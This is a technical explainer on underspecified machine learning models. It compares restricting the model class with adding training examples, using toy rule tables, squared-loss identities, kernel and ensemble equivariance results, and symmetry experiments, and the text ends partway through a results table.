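# Constraining the model class or adding training examples to fix underspecified machine learning models

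## What is an underspecified model, and what are the two remedies?

Supervised machine learning fits a function to examples. A developer collects inputs paired with correct answers, such as photographs labeled with the animals they show, and a training procedure adjusts the function until its outputs match those answers. The developer then tests the resulting model on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training. If accuracy on these examples is high, developers usually conclude that the model has learned the task.

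A model is underspecified when its training procedure can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of image labels that go together with both an object and its background, such as birds in nature and cars in cities. A model can label the bird images correctly by recognizing either the birds or the trees. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these two models if every bird is pictured among trees, but the models behave differently on a photo of a bird in a street.

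Two remedies recur in the literature. A developer can restrict the model class, which is the set of functions the learner can return, to exclude the unwanted functions. Or the developer can add training examples that the unwanted functions get wrong, which is called augmentation. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025), a study of survival predictions for prostate cancer patients, describes both. It cites Teney and colleagues and an earlier method by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) for constraints, and the work of McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) on language inference for augmentation.

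### The set of equally good models

The standard definition comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a preprint that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) later published in revised form in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Their unit is the pipeline, by which they mean the whole procedure for training and validating a predictor. Let F be the model class, and let R(f) be the expected error of a function f on fresh data from the training source. F* is then the subset of F whose error is close to the best attainable. With a small tolerance ε, one can write it as

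F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }.

A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct members of F*. Strictly, the term describes the pipeline, and "an underspecified model" is shorthand for a model that such a pipeline produced.

All models in F* have nearly equal held-out accuracy, so a developer cannot use it to choose among them. Distinguishing them requires a stress test, which evaluates a required behaviour that in-distribution accuracy, the accuracy on held-out data from the training source, does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types. The first breaks accuracy down by subgroup, for example by measuring a skin-condition classifier's accuracy separately for each skin type. The second changes the source of the data, for example by testing an eye-disease model on images from a camera not used in training. The third changes only one thing in an input and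 checks whether the output changes.

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training data. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, roughly twenty times the spread on clean images. A single model would have revealed the drop in accuracy but not the wider spread, which is the sign of underspecification. The训练 pipeline left open how the models should treat pixelated images, so their accuracy on those images depended on the seed. D'Amour and Heller (2021) add in *How Underspecification Presents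 Challenges for Machine Learning* that a much larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, varied in a similar way when only the seed of its final training stage changed.

The same thing happens in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser built around a two-billion-parameter language model six times, changing only the seed. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice, where the model with the best held-out score did worst. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only small random details of training, such as the order of the data. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a formal test found no outlier among them, and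 three runs of a model four times the size showed the same pattern (0.06 points against 2.66). The gap can be even wider for requirements other than accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) report ten digit classifiers whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the share of inputs on which a verifier could prove their answers stable had a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

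Disagreement between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is only weak evidence against it. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well, and a strong bias can lead every run to the same member of F*. Teney and colleagues note that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models, which is why their method deliberately makes the models differ.

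### Two features and four rules

To compare the remedies in a small example, suppose that every input has a shape, x1, which is round (0) or square (1), and a colour, x2, which is blue (0) or red (1). The label should follow the shape. But the training data contain only blue circles, labelled 0, and red squares, labelled 1. The held-out data come from the same source.

There are four possible inputs, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Four of them fit the data:

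| Input | Label in the data | Shape (x1) | Colour (x2) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square (1,0) | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle (0,1) | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These four rules are F*. Each scores 100% on held-out data, and no two of them agree on both of the missing inputs.

A very small change can determine which of the four rules a learner returns. The straight line that separates the two training points with the widest margin is x1 + x2 = 1, and the blue square and the red circle both lie exactly on it. A slight change to the weights, such as one caused by a different random seed, shifts the line so that each of these two shapes falls on one side or the other, and any of the four rules can result.

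A constraint that bars the learner from using colour leaves only four rules in the model class: always 0, always 1, shape, and the reverse of shape. The existing training data rule out three of these, so the learner returns the shape rule. This remedy required knowing that colour does not matter, but it needed no new examples.

Augmentation can also select the shape rule. If we add a blue square with the label 1, the colour rule and AND both get it wrong, which rules out half of the candidates and leaves shape and OR. Ruling out OR takes a different example, a red circle with the label 0. Each added input is a counterexample, a labelled example on which the wanted rule and some unwanted rule disagree.

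A constraint helps only if it removes unwanted members of F*, and a developer can shrink the model class F a great deal without removing any. Suppose the developer requires the rule to be monotonic, so that the output never falls when either feature rises from 0 to 1. That cuts the class from sixteen rules to six, but all four members of F* are among the six. Allowing only linear thresholds, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off, leaves fourteen of the sixteen rules, again including all of F*.

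Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the volume of the largest set of models that fit the data and contradict one another almost everywhere else, divided by the volume of the whole class. If we count rules instead of volumes, the example starts at 2/16, since at most two of the four fitting rules (shape and colour, say) contradict each other on both missing inputs. Barring colour leaves one fitting rule in a class of four, so the ratio doubles to 1/4 even though the ambiguity is gone. The measure makes sense for comparing datasets while the class stays fixed, but it is a bad guide to whether a constraint worked. In practice, they look at how many mutually different models they can train, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

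### Hard and soft constraints

Barring colour was a hard constraint, meaning that every function in the class satisfies it for all inputs. One way to impose it is to delete the colour feature before training. The model is then guaranteed not to use colour, but if the developer was wrong and colour matters, more data cannot correct the mistake, because the class contains no functions that use colour.

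A soft constraint leaves the class as it was and adds a penalty to the training loss. For the toy case the loss might be

L(f) = E(f) + λ·S(f),

where E(f) is the share of training examples that f gets wrong, S(f) is the share of training examples whose output changes when their colour changes, and λ is a positive weight that the developer sets. All four members of F* have E = 0. The colour rule has S = 1. AND and OR each have S = 1/2, and the shape rule has S = 0. Any positive λ, however small, therefore makes the shape rule the best of the sixteen. (The reverse of the colour rule and other oddities fail on E.)

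In real problems, the developer usually measures the penalty at or near the training inputs, and a function that behaves well there can still behave badly further away. Training also stops at approximate solutions, so a small penalty may leave a small violation. But soft constraints are often easier to work with. Teney and colleagues wanted their models to differ only in ways that matter for natural images. A strict version of this requirement failed in early trials because it was hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a penalty, which trained easily and tolerated an imperfect description of natural images.

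In a broad sense, nearly every remedy narrows the choice of function. Miller's workshop talk surveying the approaches, *Underspecification, inductive bias, and hybrid modeling*, describes them as typically introducing an inductive bias that constrains the solution space. D'Amour and Heller list data augmentation alongside pretraining and the use of causal structure, and pretraining doesn't fit neatly into either of the two remedies. The narrower distinction between constraints and augmentation is still worth keeping, because adding a constraint requires someone to state the desired property and find a way to build it in or penalise its absence, while augmentation requires someone to find or make the right inputs and label them correctly.

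### More data and different data

Teney and colleagues point out that examples drawn independently from a single distribution do not determine a model's behaviour outside that distribution, however many there are. Collecting more data, a common first response to a misbehaving model, may therefore not help. In the toy case, a million more blue circles and red squares would change nothing, since all four rules label every one of them correctly. Heterogeneous data can determine behaviour outside the distribution, for instance if they come from several environments or include counterfactual examples, which are inputs altered in one respect and paired with the label that then applies.

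Real data sources are rarely as pure as the toy one. If one square in ten thousand is blue, collecting more data of the same kind will slowly add counterexamples. But a rule that fails on one input in ten thousand has nearly perfect held-out accuracy, so it stays in F* for any tolerance a practitioner would use.

The speech experiment offers a rough check. Ginjala and colleagues repeated their training with different amounts of data and tracked how much the models differed across seeds, chiefly in how unequally they served different groups of speakers. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased these differences by a factor of 1.37, and making three passes over the 460 hours instead of one did not help. Adding 500 hours from a harder part of the collection, for 960 in total, reduced the differences on most measures but did not eliminate them. This suggests that variety may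 have helped where volume did not, but the last step increased both, and a separate attempt to distinguish their effects did not reach statistical significance. Nobody chose the extra recordings to contradict a particular unwanted function, so they were different data but not targeted counterexamples.

Counterexamples also have limits. In the toy case, two of them completed the table, so the learner had nothing left to guess. Photographs have far too many possible variants to cover this way. Added examples determine the model's behaviour on the inputs they cover, and the learner's inductive bias governs how far that behaviour generalises. The developer also has to suspect that colour is a problem before thinking to add a blue square.

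### When the data favour the wrong rule

So far the shape and colour rules have fit the data equally well, but the wrong rule can also fit better. Suppose the label always follows the true shape, but the camera records the wrong shape in 5% of the pictures, while the colour matches the label in 99% of them. The shape rule then scores 95% on held-out data and the colour rule 99%. If the tolerance is below four points, F* no longer includes the shape rule.

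D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate, structural kind of failure, in which good performance on the training source conflicts with the behaviour that the application needs. The learner's own criterion favours a different model, whereas in an underspecified pipeline a suitable model is available but nothing makes the learner choose it. In a structural failure, more data of the same kind do harm, if anything, because they make the learner more certain to rely on colour.

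Both remedies still work in the structural case, but they now have to outweigh evidence for the colour rule instead of just breaking a tie. With the penalty above, the loss is 0.05 for the shape rule and 0.01 + λ for the colour rule, so the shape rule has the lower loss only if λ exceeds 0.04. When both rules fit the data equally well, a handful of counterexamples would be enough. Here, if the colour rule fails on all of them and the camera is as unreliable as before, they must make up slightly more than 4% of the training set before the shape rule has the lower error.

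In the structural case, barring colour also lowers held-out accuracy from 99% to 95%, which is a real loss for anyone whose pictures will keep coming from the same source.

### What a constraint should cost

D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that where underspecification is the main problem, constraints suited to the application need not reduce in-distribution accuracy. To see why, let C be the set of functions with the required property. If C overlaps F*, a learner restricted to C can still choose a near-optimal function, so its lowest attainable error rises by at most ε. In the toy case where the data don't distinguish the shape rule from the colour rule, ruling out colour doesn't reduce accuracy because the shape rule was already in F*.

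For this to hold in practice, two more conditions must be met. The constrained class must contain an accurate function, which a developer cannot determine from the held-out score of an unconstrained model. The training procedure must also find that function, which depends on optimisation and the amount of data. A constraint that makes the search harder could lower accuracy even if the smaller class contains an accurate function. A constraint could also raise accuracy when data are scarce, by removing functions that fit the sample by chance.

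Vallon and colleagues say that their results agree with the claim, and they also found that constraints which contradict clinical knowledge made their predictions worse. The second finding is to be expected, since a false requirement is likely to exclude all of F*. It also means that a drop in held-out accuracy after adding a constraint is hard to interpret by itself. The constraint may have ruled out a pattern that predicts well in the data but will not hold in use, in which case the model is more reliable despite the drop. Alternatively, the requirement may have been wrong, or training may have failed to find a good function that was still available.

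## When do a constraint and added examples lead to the same model?

In the example with shapes and colours, two features left four rules that fit the data, and this number grows very quickly as features are added. With d binary features there are 2^d possible inputs. If the training data label only the all-0 input and the all-1 input, an unrestricted learner can assign either label to each of the others, so 2^(2^d − 2) functions fit. For d = 10, that is 2^1022 functions, and a developer needs 1,022 more labels, one for every remaining input, to single out one function by augmentation alone.

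Now suppose the model class contains only the ten functions that copy a single feature. All ten fit the two labelled inputs, but one more labelled input can rule out all but one of them. For example, if feature 3 is 1, all the other features are 0, and the label is 1, only "copy feature 3" gives the right answer.

Goldman and Kearns (1995), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, call this kind of count the teaching dimension of a class. It is the number of labelled examples that a teacher who knows the target needs to rule out every other function in the class, when the target is the hardest one to teach. It is 1,024 for the unrestricted functions of ten binary features and 1 for the single-feature functions. The figure of 1 depends on the teacher knowing the answer. A developer who doesn't know which feature is right can choose inputs that split the remaining candidates in half, and then needs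 at most four labels. If the inputs are drawn at random, each label removes about half of the wrong candidates, and after ten labels the chance that any survive is below 1%.

A constraint like this uses knowledge that does not come from the training examples. Abu-Mostafa called such knowledge a hint in a series of papers from the early 1990s, including *Hints and the VC dimension* (1993). A hint is any known property of the target function, such as a symmetry. The developer can build a hint into the model class or add examples that illustrate it.

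Constraining the model class and adding training examples sometimes produce the same model. Suppose the order of the ten features is irrelevant, so the label depends only on how many of them are 1. There are eleven possible counts and the data already cover two, so a learner restricted to functions of this count needs nine more labels. With augmentation, the developer labels one input for each missing count and copies its label to every rearrangement of that input. The set of all rearrangements of an input is its orbit, and the nine orbits together contain exactly the 1,022 missing inputs. Both methods therefore use nine new labels and produce the same function.

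The results differ when no input in an orbit has a label. If the training data include no input with five 1s, the constraint leaves two ways to label the 252 such inputs, because they must all share a label, while augmentation leaves 2^252. Neither remedy determines which label is correct for these inputs.

### The loss over an orbit

Most learners minimise a loss instead of eliminating functions one by one, and for squared loss there is an exact relation between the two remedies. A function is invariant if its output is the same for every member of an orbit. Suppose a training input has k versions in its orbit, all with the target y, and the model's predictions for them are p_1, …, p_k, with mean m. Write each error as

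p_i − y = (m − y) + (p_i − m),

then square it and average over the orbit. The cross term is 2(m − y)(p_i − m), which averages to zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. This leaves

average of (p_i − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (p_i − m)².

The left side is the loss on the augmented data. The right side is the loss of the averaged prediction plus the variance of the predictions along the orbit. If the target is 1 and the predictions are 0.6 and 1.2, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean prediction is 0.9, with a squared error of 0.01, and the variance is 0.09.

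Augmentation is therefore a soft constraint. It penalizes variation only along the orbits of training inputs, with the weight λ fixed at 1. A hard constraint makes the variance zero on every orbit, including those with no training example. The same identity holds for equivariant targets, which change in a prescribed way when the input is transformed, if we first transform each prediction back and this step preserves distances. For other convex losses, the average loss over an orbit is still at least the loss of the average prediction, but the difference is no longer a variance.

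Two papers from 1995 derived early versions of this equivalence. Bishop, in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered adding a little random noise to copies of each input. If the noise has variance s², the predictions on the copies have a variance of roughly s² times the squared gradient of the function, so training on noisy copies penalises steep functions. Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, considered enlarging the dataset by applying groups of transformations to the inputs. He gave conditions under which the cost on the enlarged dataset equals the original cost plus a penalty, and showed that for an unbiased model this term penalises changes in the output when the input is transformed.

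### What invariance is worth

A similar identity holds for test error. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, assume that the target is invariant, that the noise in the labels is independent of the input and averages zero, and that every transformed version of an input is equally likely to occur. Take any model f, however it was trained, and let f̄ be the model that averages f's predictions over each orbit. Then

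test error of f − test error of f̄ = average variance of f's predictions along an orbit.

The right side is zero only if f is already invariant on the inputs that occur, so averaging strictly improves every other model. Earlier arguments relied on worst-case measures of a class's size, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. Abu-Mostafa noted that requiring invariance cannot increase it. But Elesedy and Zaidi point out that a smaller VC dimension doesn't prove that invariance helps in a particular problem, because ordinary training might already favour invariant functions there.

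For linear regression they calculate the benefit exactly. With d Gaussian features of equal variance, noise variance σ² and n > d + 1 training examples, averaging an ordinary least-squares model reduces its expected test error by

σ² · a / (n − d − 1),

where a is the number of dimensions that the invariance requirement removes from the space of weights. Let d = 10, σ² = 1 and n = 31. If the target is invariant to reordering the features, all ten weights must be equal, so a = 9 and the benefit is 0.45. If it is only invariant to changing the sign of one feature, then a = 1 and the benefit is 0.05. With 211 examples the two figures fall to 0.045 and 0.005. Invariance is thus worth most when it removes a large part of the class and data are scarce. (When n is close to d the benefit is infinite, because ordinary least squares becomes unstable there.)

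The later *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) extends the question beyond linear models. The linear result compares an invariant model with one trained with neither a constraint nor augmentation, so it shows that using the symmetry helps, but not that a constraint is better than augmentation.

### When the two are identical

A linear model with two weights is enough to compare the options. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, which does not change when the features are swapped, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the label 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The test error below is for independent features with mean 0 and variance 1.

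| Method | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Train without a remedy, then average over the swap | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Augment with (0, 1), labelled 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Require the two weights to be equal | (1, 1) | 0 |

Augmentation and the constraint give the same model here, which is invariant for every input, not only the two in the training set. Averaging after training also gives an invariant model, but that model predicts 0.5 for the training example.

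Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, state a general version of this result, which they credit to Li and colleagues (2019). It concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts using a measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel, and penalises large functions. The result applies if the group of transformations is finite and the kernel is a standard one that depends only on the inner product of two inputs. Adding every transformed copy of every training example then gives exactly the same function, for any dataset, as training on the original data with the kernel averaged over the group.

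In ridge regression, augmentation is no weaker than the constraint, even though it enforces the symmetry only at the sampled points. Take the function that minimises the total of the loss and the size penalty, and apply any one of the transformations to its inputs. The new function has the same loss on the augmented data, because the dataset already contains all the transformed copies, and it has the same size penalty, so it also minimises the total. But ridge regression has only one minimiser, so the two functions must be the same, which means that the minimiser is invariant everywhere.

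Mei and colleagues also calculate how much data this saves. They assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere or the corners of a hypercube, and that the target is invariant. To learn a polynomial of degree ℓ in d dimensions, a standard kernel needs more than about d^ℓ examples. If the target is invariant to cyclic shifts, an invariant kernel needs only about d^(ℓ−1), a factor of d fewer. In their simulations with d = 30, the error on a cubic target fell at a sample size of order d² with the invariant kernel and of order d³ with the standard one. Because of the equivalence, full augmentation yields the same saving. In one of their cases the group is infinite and the saving is still a factor of d, so the saving is not always equal to the number of copies per example.

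They also find that averaging a standard kernel model after training brings no significant improvement in this regime. This is compatible with the strict benefit that Elesedy and Zaidi proved, because that benefit equals the model's variance along orbits, and here there is little to remove. A standard kernel model in this regime already recovers the low-degree part of the target almost exactly, and that part is invariant. The remaining error comes from higher-degree terms that the model hasn't learned. Averaging cannot supply them, so the symmetry has to enter during training, through the kernel or the data.

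The two remedies still differ here in how much computation they require. Kernel methods compare every pair of training examples. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image has 784 cyclic shifts. Full augmentation would produce about 47 million examples, while the averaged kernel uses only the original 60,000.

### Neural networks and averages of many runs

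The argument above requires a single minimiser. A neural network usually has many sets of weights that fit the data, so symmetric data do not guarantee that each trained network is symmetric. With such data, though, training is equally likely to end in a function or in any transformed version of it, provided that the random starting weights favour none of these versions. The average of the trained networks over all possible runs is then equivariant, even if individual networks are not.

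Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that training on augmented data can make an ensemble exactly equivariant. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different starting weights, and its prediction is the average of theirs. The proof applies to infinitely large ensembles of infinitely wide networks, trained with squared loss on a dataset fully augmented with a finite group of transformations. Such an ensemble is equivariant at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Before training, this is trivial because the average prediction is zero everywhere. Real ensembles have finitely many members of finite width, and no dataset can contain an image rotated by every angle, so in practice the property holds only approximately.

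*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) later removed the assumption of infinite width. Its proof covers any compact group, including continuous rotations, and allows random augmentation and stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, in which each step uses a small random batch of examples. The result still requires averaging over many runs.

These theorems show that augmentation is much closer to a hard constraint than the loss identity alone suggests. Augmentation penalises variance only on training orbits, but the ensemble's variance vanishes on all orbits. An equivariant ensemble can still be consistently wrong on an orbit with no training example, just as an invariant model can. The theorems also don't limit how much the individual networks disagree, so they give no guarantee to a developer who deploys a single network.

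*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) studies averaging the weights of several snapshots from one training run as a substitute for training many networks, which takes more compute. Near the end of training, the random choice of batches makes the weights fluctuate around a minimum of the loss. Averaging T snapshots taken far enough apart reduces the expected contribution of these fluctuations to the loss by a factor of about T, including the part that breaks the symmetry. For infinitely wide classifiers, the paper shows that equivariance improves more than the loss as a whole, so better training alone does not explain the effect.

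Their analysis assumes that training has already converged near a minimum whose weights are equivariant. It therefore explains how averaging removes noise around a symmetric solution, but not whether training on augmented data will find one.

### Where augmentation needs more examples

So far the model class has been flexible enough to fit all the transformed copies. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) ask how many examples a learner needs for classification when the class may not be that flexible. They assume that an example and its transformed copies all have the same true label, and they define augmentation as choosing a function from the class that fits the augmented data as well as possible. Augmentation is not optimal in any of the three settings they consider.

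Augmentation helps in the most favourable setting, where the class contains a function that is correct on natural inputs and on all their transformed copies. Shao and colleagues show that a learner with no information about the transformations can need far more examples in this setting. But augmentation uses only the symmetry of the training inputs, and a better method also uses the symmetry of the input it has to classify.

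A small version of their construction shows the difference. Let the inputs be 1, 2, 3, 4 and their negatives, with a change of sign as the transformation. Each function in the class assigns the label 1 to exactly two of the positive numbers and 0 to every other input. Suppose the true function labels 1 and 2 as 1, and only 3 and 4 occur in the data, both with label 0. After the learner sees 3, augmentation adds −3 with label 0, which rules out nothing because every function in the class already labels −3 as 0. Three functions still fit, and two of them are wrong about 4. A learner that uses the orbit of 4 can label it correctly without any training examples, because every function in the class labels −4 as 0 and 4 must have the same label as −4.

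The number of examples that augmentation needs grows in proportion to the size of the construction, while the orbit-based method needs none at any size. A hard constraint would do even worse than augmentation, because no function in the class is invariant on all inputs, so the restricted class would be empty. The optimal method of Shao and colleagues works out a separate prediction for each test input and doesn't have to return a function from the class, so it is neither of the two remedies.

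But the gap is wide only for rather peculiar classes. Shao and colleagues also consider k images with n rotated versions each, and a class flexible enough to label all the versions in any way, as a large neural network might be. This class has VC dimension nk. The quantities that determine how many examples augmentation and the optimal method need both equal k, so augmentation is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

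Augmentation can do harm when the class contains a function that is correct on natural inputs but none that is also correct on the transformed copies. In their example, photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the backgrounds. The class contains only two functions, "water background means water bird" and its reverse. One ordinary labelled photograph is enough to choose between them. After augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds, so both functions are wrong on exactly half of the data and the learner can no longer distinguish them.

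The harm in this example is lower accuracy on natural photographs. A developer who wants a model that recognises birds on any background would reject both functions anyway. For them, the failure on the augmented data is useful evidence that the model class lacks the function they want.

In the hardest setting, no function in the class is perfect even on natural inputs. Shao and colleagues show that here, as in the bird example, a learner can reach the best possible accuracy only if it tracks which examples are original and which are copies, which standard augmentation does not do. Most of their results on augmentation also require the transformations to form a group, which roughly means that any transformation can be undone and any two can be combined. Cropping an image and perturbing it slightly do not meet this requirement, and Shao and colleagues leave the right theory for such cases as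 an open question.

*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) examines the drawbacks of training on inputs that rarely or never occur naturally. It derives an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the expected difference between a model's error on new data and its error in training. The limit has three parts, which measure how far the augmented data differ from the original data, how strongly the trained model depends on the particular training examples, and how sensitive it is to the choice of transformations. All three depend on the largest distance that a transformation can move an input. Larger transformations reduce the model's memorisation of examples but make the augmented data less like the original data. This fits the common experience that mild augmentation helps and aggressive augmentation hurts. A trade-off in the upper limit doesn't prove a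 trade-off in the error itself, but the limit did follow the measured gap in the paper's experiments on small images.

### How correct examples can raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labelled examples can increase a model's error, even without noise and with the true function in the model class. This can happen even though each added example can only shrink the set of functions that fit, and the true function always stays in that set.

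In their example, with numbers filled in, a linear model has three weights, and the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with the label 1. It determines the third weight and leaves the other two free, so a learner that prefers small weights returns (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, also 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

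Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each feature varies in the test data. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the test error is the squared error in each weight times the variance of its feature, summed over the features. Suppose the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 10. Before the addition, only the first weight was wrong, and the test error was 1. Afterwards, both weights are wrong by 0.5, and the test error is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With these true weights, the error rises whenever the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

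The added example affects the learner only through the equation w1 + w2 = 1. Here too, imposing this equation as a hard constraint would produce the same model with the same error, so both remedies make the model worse.

The cause is the learner's inductive bias. Once the equation is in place, infinitely many functions still fit, and the learner chooses among them by the size of the weights, treating all directions alike. The test error counts the second direction ten times as heavily as the first. Raghunathan and colleagues give three conditions under which the error cannot rise:

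- The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that the learner's preference matches the test error. In the example, the error then falls from 1 to 0.5.
- The original and added examples together determine all the weights. Adding (1, 0, 0), with the label 1, as well as (1, 1, 0) would bring the error to zero.
- There is a single added example, and it lies along one of the principal directions of the data. In this case, that means that only one of its features differs from zero.

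Mei and colleagues assumed uniform inputs when they calculated the savings from data augmentation. Uniform inputs meet the equal-variance condition, so their positive result doesn't conflict with this negative one.

Raghunathan and colleagues also illustrate the effect by fitting smooth curves to a staircase-shaped function. A few ordinary training points lie close to a straight line, so the fitted curve is nearly straight and fairly accurate everywhere. Adding correct points right next to the originals flattens the curve locally to match the steps. Because the curve must stay smooth, it then bends away from the true function where data are sparse.

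One solution is robust self-training, which earlier work introduced for a different purpose. The developer first trains an ordinary model without the added examples and uses it to predict labels for a large pool of unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a new model that must fit the original and added examples while staying as close as possible to the first model's predictions on the pool. This method measures closeness on realistic inputs instead of by the size of the weights.

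In the three-weight example, this means choosing w1 and w2 to minimise w1² + 10·w2² subject to w1 + w2 = 1. The solution is w1 = 10/11 and w2 = 1/11, and the test error is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.75 for the augmented one. Of all the models that satisfy the equation, the new model is the closest to the ordinary model when distance is measured by test error. Because the true function also satisfies the equation, moving to this closest model can never increase the test error, whatever numbers the example uses.

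The proof covers linear regression without noise and requires the labels on the added examples to be correct. The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and report that it improved accuracy on both ordinary and perturbed images compared with training on perturbed images alone. It helped most when labelled data were scarce, which is also when training on perturbed images reduced accuracy on ordinary images the most.

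## Which remedy works better when the desired behaviour is a symmetry?

The energy of an isolated molecule does not depend on which way the molecule points. If a model predicts this energy from atomic coordinates, its output should be invariant to rotation. If the model also predicts the force on each atom, the forces should be equivariant, meaning that they rotate with the molecule. High accuracy on held-out molecules does not guarantee either property, especially if the dataset stores every molecule in a conventional orientation.

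Symmetries allow an unusually fair comparison of the two remedies, because both can use the same knowledge. A developer who knows the symmetry can build it into the network as a hard constraint, or can augment the training data with transformed copies of existing examples, such as rotations, whose correct labels follow from the symmetry. The two remedies are provably equivalent for some kernel methods and for averages over many networks, but theory does not guarantee this for a single trained network. In experiments on single networks, the constraint usually gives somewhat lower error and much more consistent answers, while augmentation is easier to add and sometimes takes much less compute to run. The difference in accuracy is often small, and in a few cases augmentation is more accurate.

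### How a network acquires a symmetry

Consider a molecule of two atoms in a plane, where one atom is offset from the other by (x, y), and suppose that its energy is x² + y². The learner fits

E = a·x² + b·y² + c·xy,

but every training molecule lies along the horizontal axis, so y = 0. The data fix a = 1 and leave b and c free. A learner that prefers small weights sets both to zero and predicts that a vertical molecule has no energy.

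Suppose the developer requires the output to stay the same under quarter turns. A quarter turn replaces (x, y) with (−y, x), which swaps the first two terms and reverses the sign of the third. Invariance therefore forces a = b and c = 0, and the existing data determine the rest. If the developer instead adds copies of the data turned by 90°, the vertical molecules fix b = 1. But xy is zero for both horizontal and vertical molecules, so the data still don't determine c. The prediction for a molecule at 45° is right only because this learner happens to favour small weights. Adding one more copy of the data, turned by 45°, would determine c.

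Developers have several ways to build a symmetry into a neural network. The simplest is orbit pooling, which runs an ordinary network f on all n rotated versions of an input and averages the outputs:

f̄(x) = (1/n) · [ f(g₁x) + … + f(gₙx) ].

Turning x beforehand only reorders the terms, so f̄ is invariant whatever the weights of f. Computing f̄ takes n evaluations of f for each input.

Weight sharing builds the symmetry into every layer. An ordinary convolutional network slides one filter across an image, so an object that moves produces the same features in a new place. An equivariant convolutional network also applies the filter in every orientation and keeps a separate output for each. When the input rotates, these outputs move and swap places in a known pattern, and the later layers preserve that pattern. Because one filter serves all orientations, the network needs fewer weights. In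 *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) built a network for fluid flows that shares its filters across the 24 rotations of a cube. It has about 246,000 weights, compared with 1.79 million for the ordinary network with the same layout.

A network cannot process every rotation of a molecule separately, because there are infinitely many. Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, instead compute a set of axes for each atom from the positions of the atoms around it. These axes turn with the molecule, so coordinates measured along them stay the same when it turns, and a largely standard network can process them. When two atoms exchange information, the network converts any vectors from one atom's axes to the other's.

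Augmentation changes the training data and leaves the network's architecture as it is. At each training step, the developer rotates the molecule at random, keeps the energy label, and applies the same rotation to the force labels. The number of distinct molecules doesn't change, but each one appears in a new orientation on every pass through the data.

### A task with an adjustable symmetry

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) designed a task whose symmetry is known exactly. The inputs are points in a flat ring. The correct label alternates between 1 and 0 around the ring, with n stretches of each, so rotating a point by 360°/n never changes its correct label. Adly varied n from 1 to 12 and flipped 5% of the labels at random. He tested training set sizes that doubled from 50 to 6,400, looking for the smallest with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.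 All the models used the same small network of 1,185 weights and differed only in how they handled rotations.

| n | No remedy | Average over the right rotations | Average over wrong rotations | Average in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | never |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 800 | never |
| 6 | 800 | 100 | 3,200 | never |
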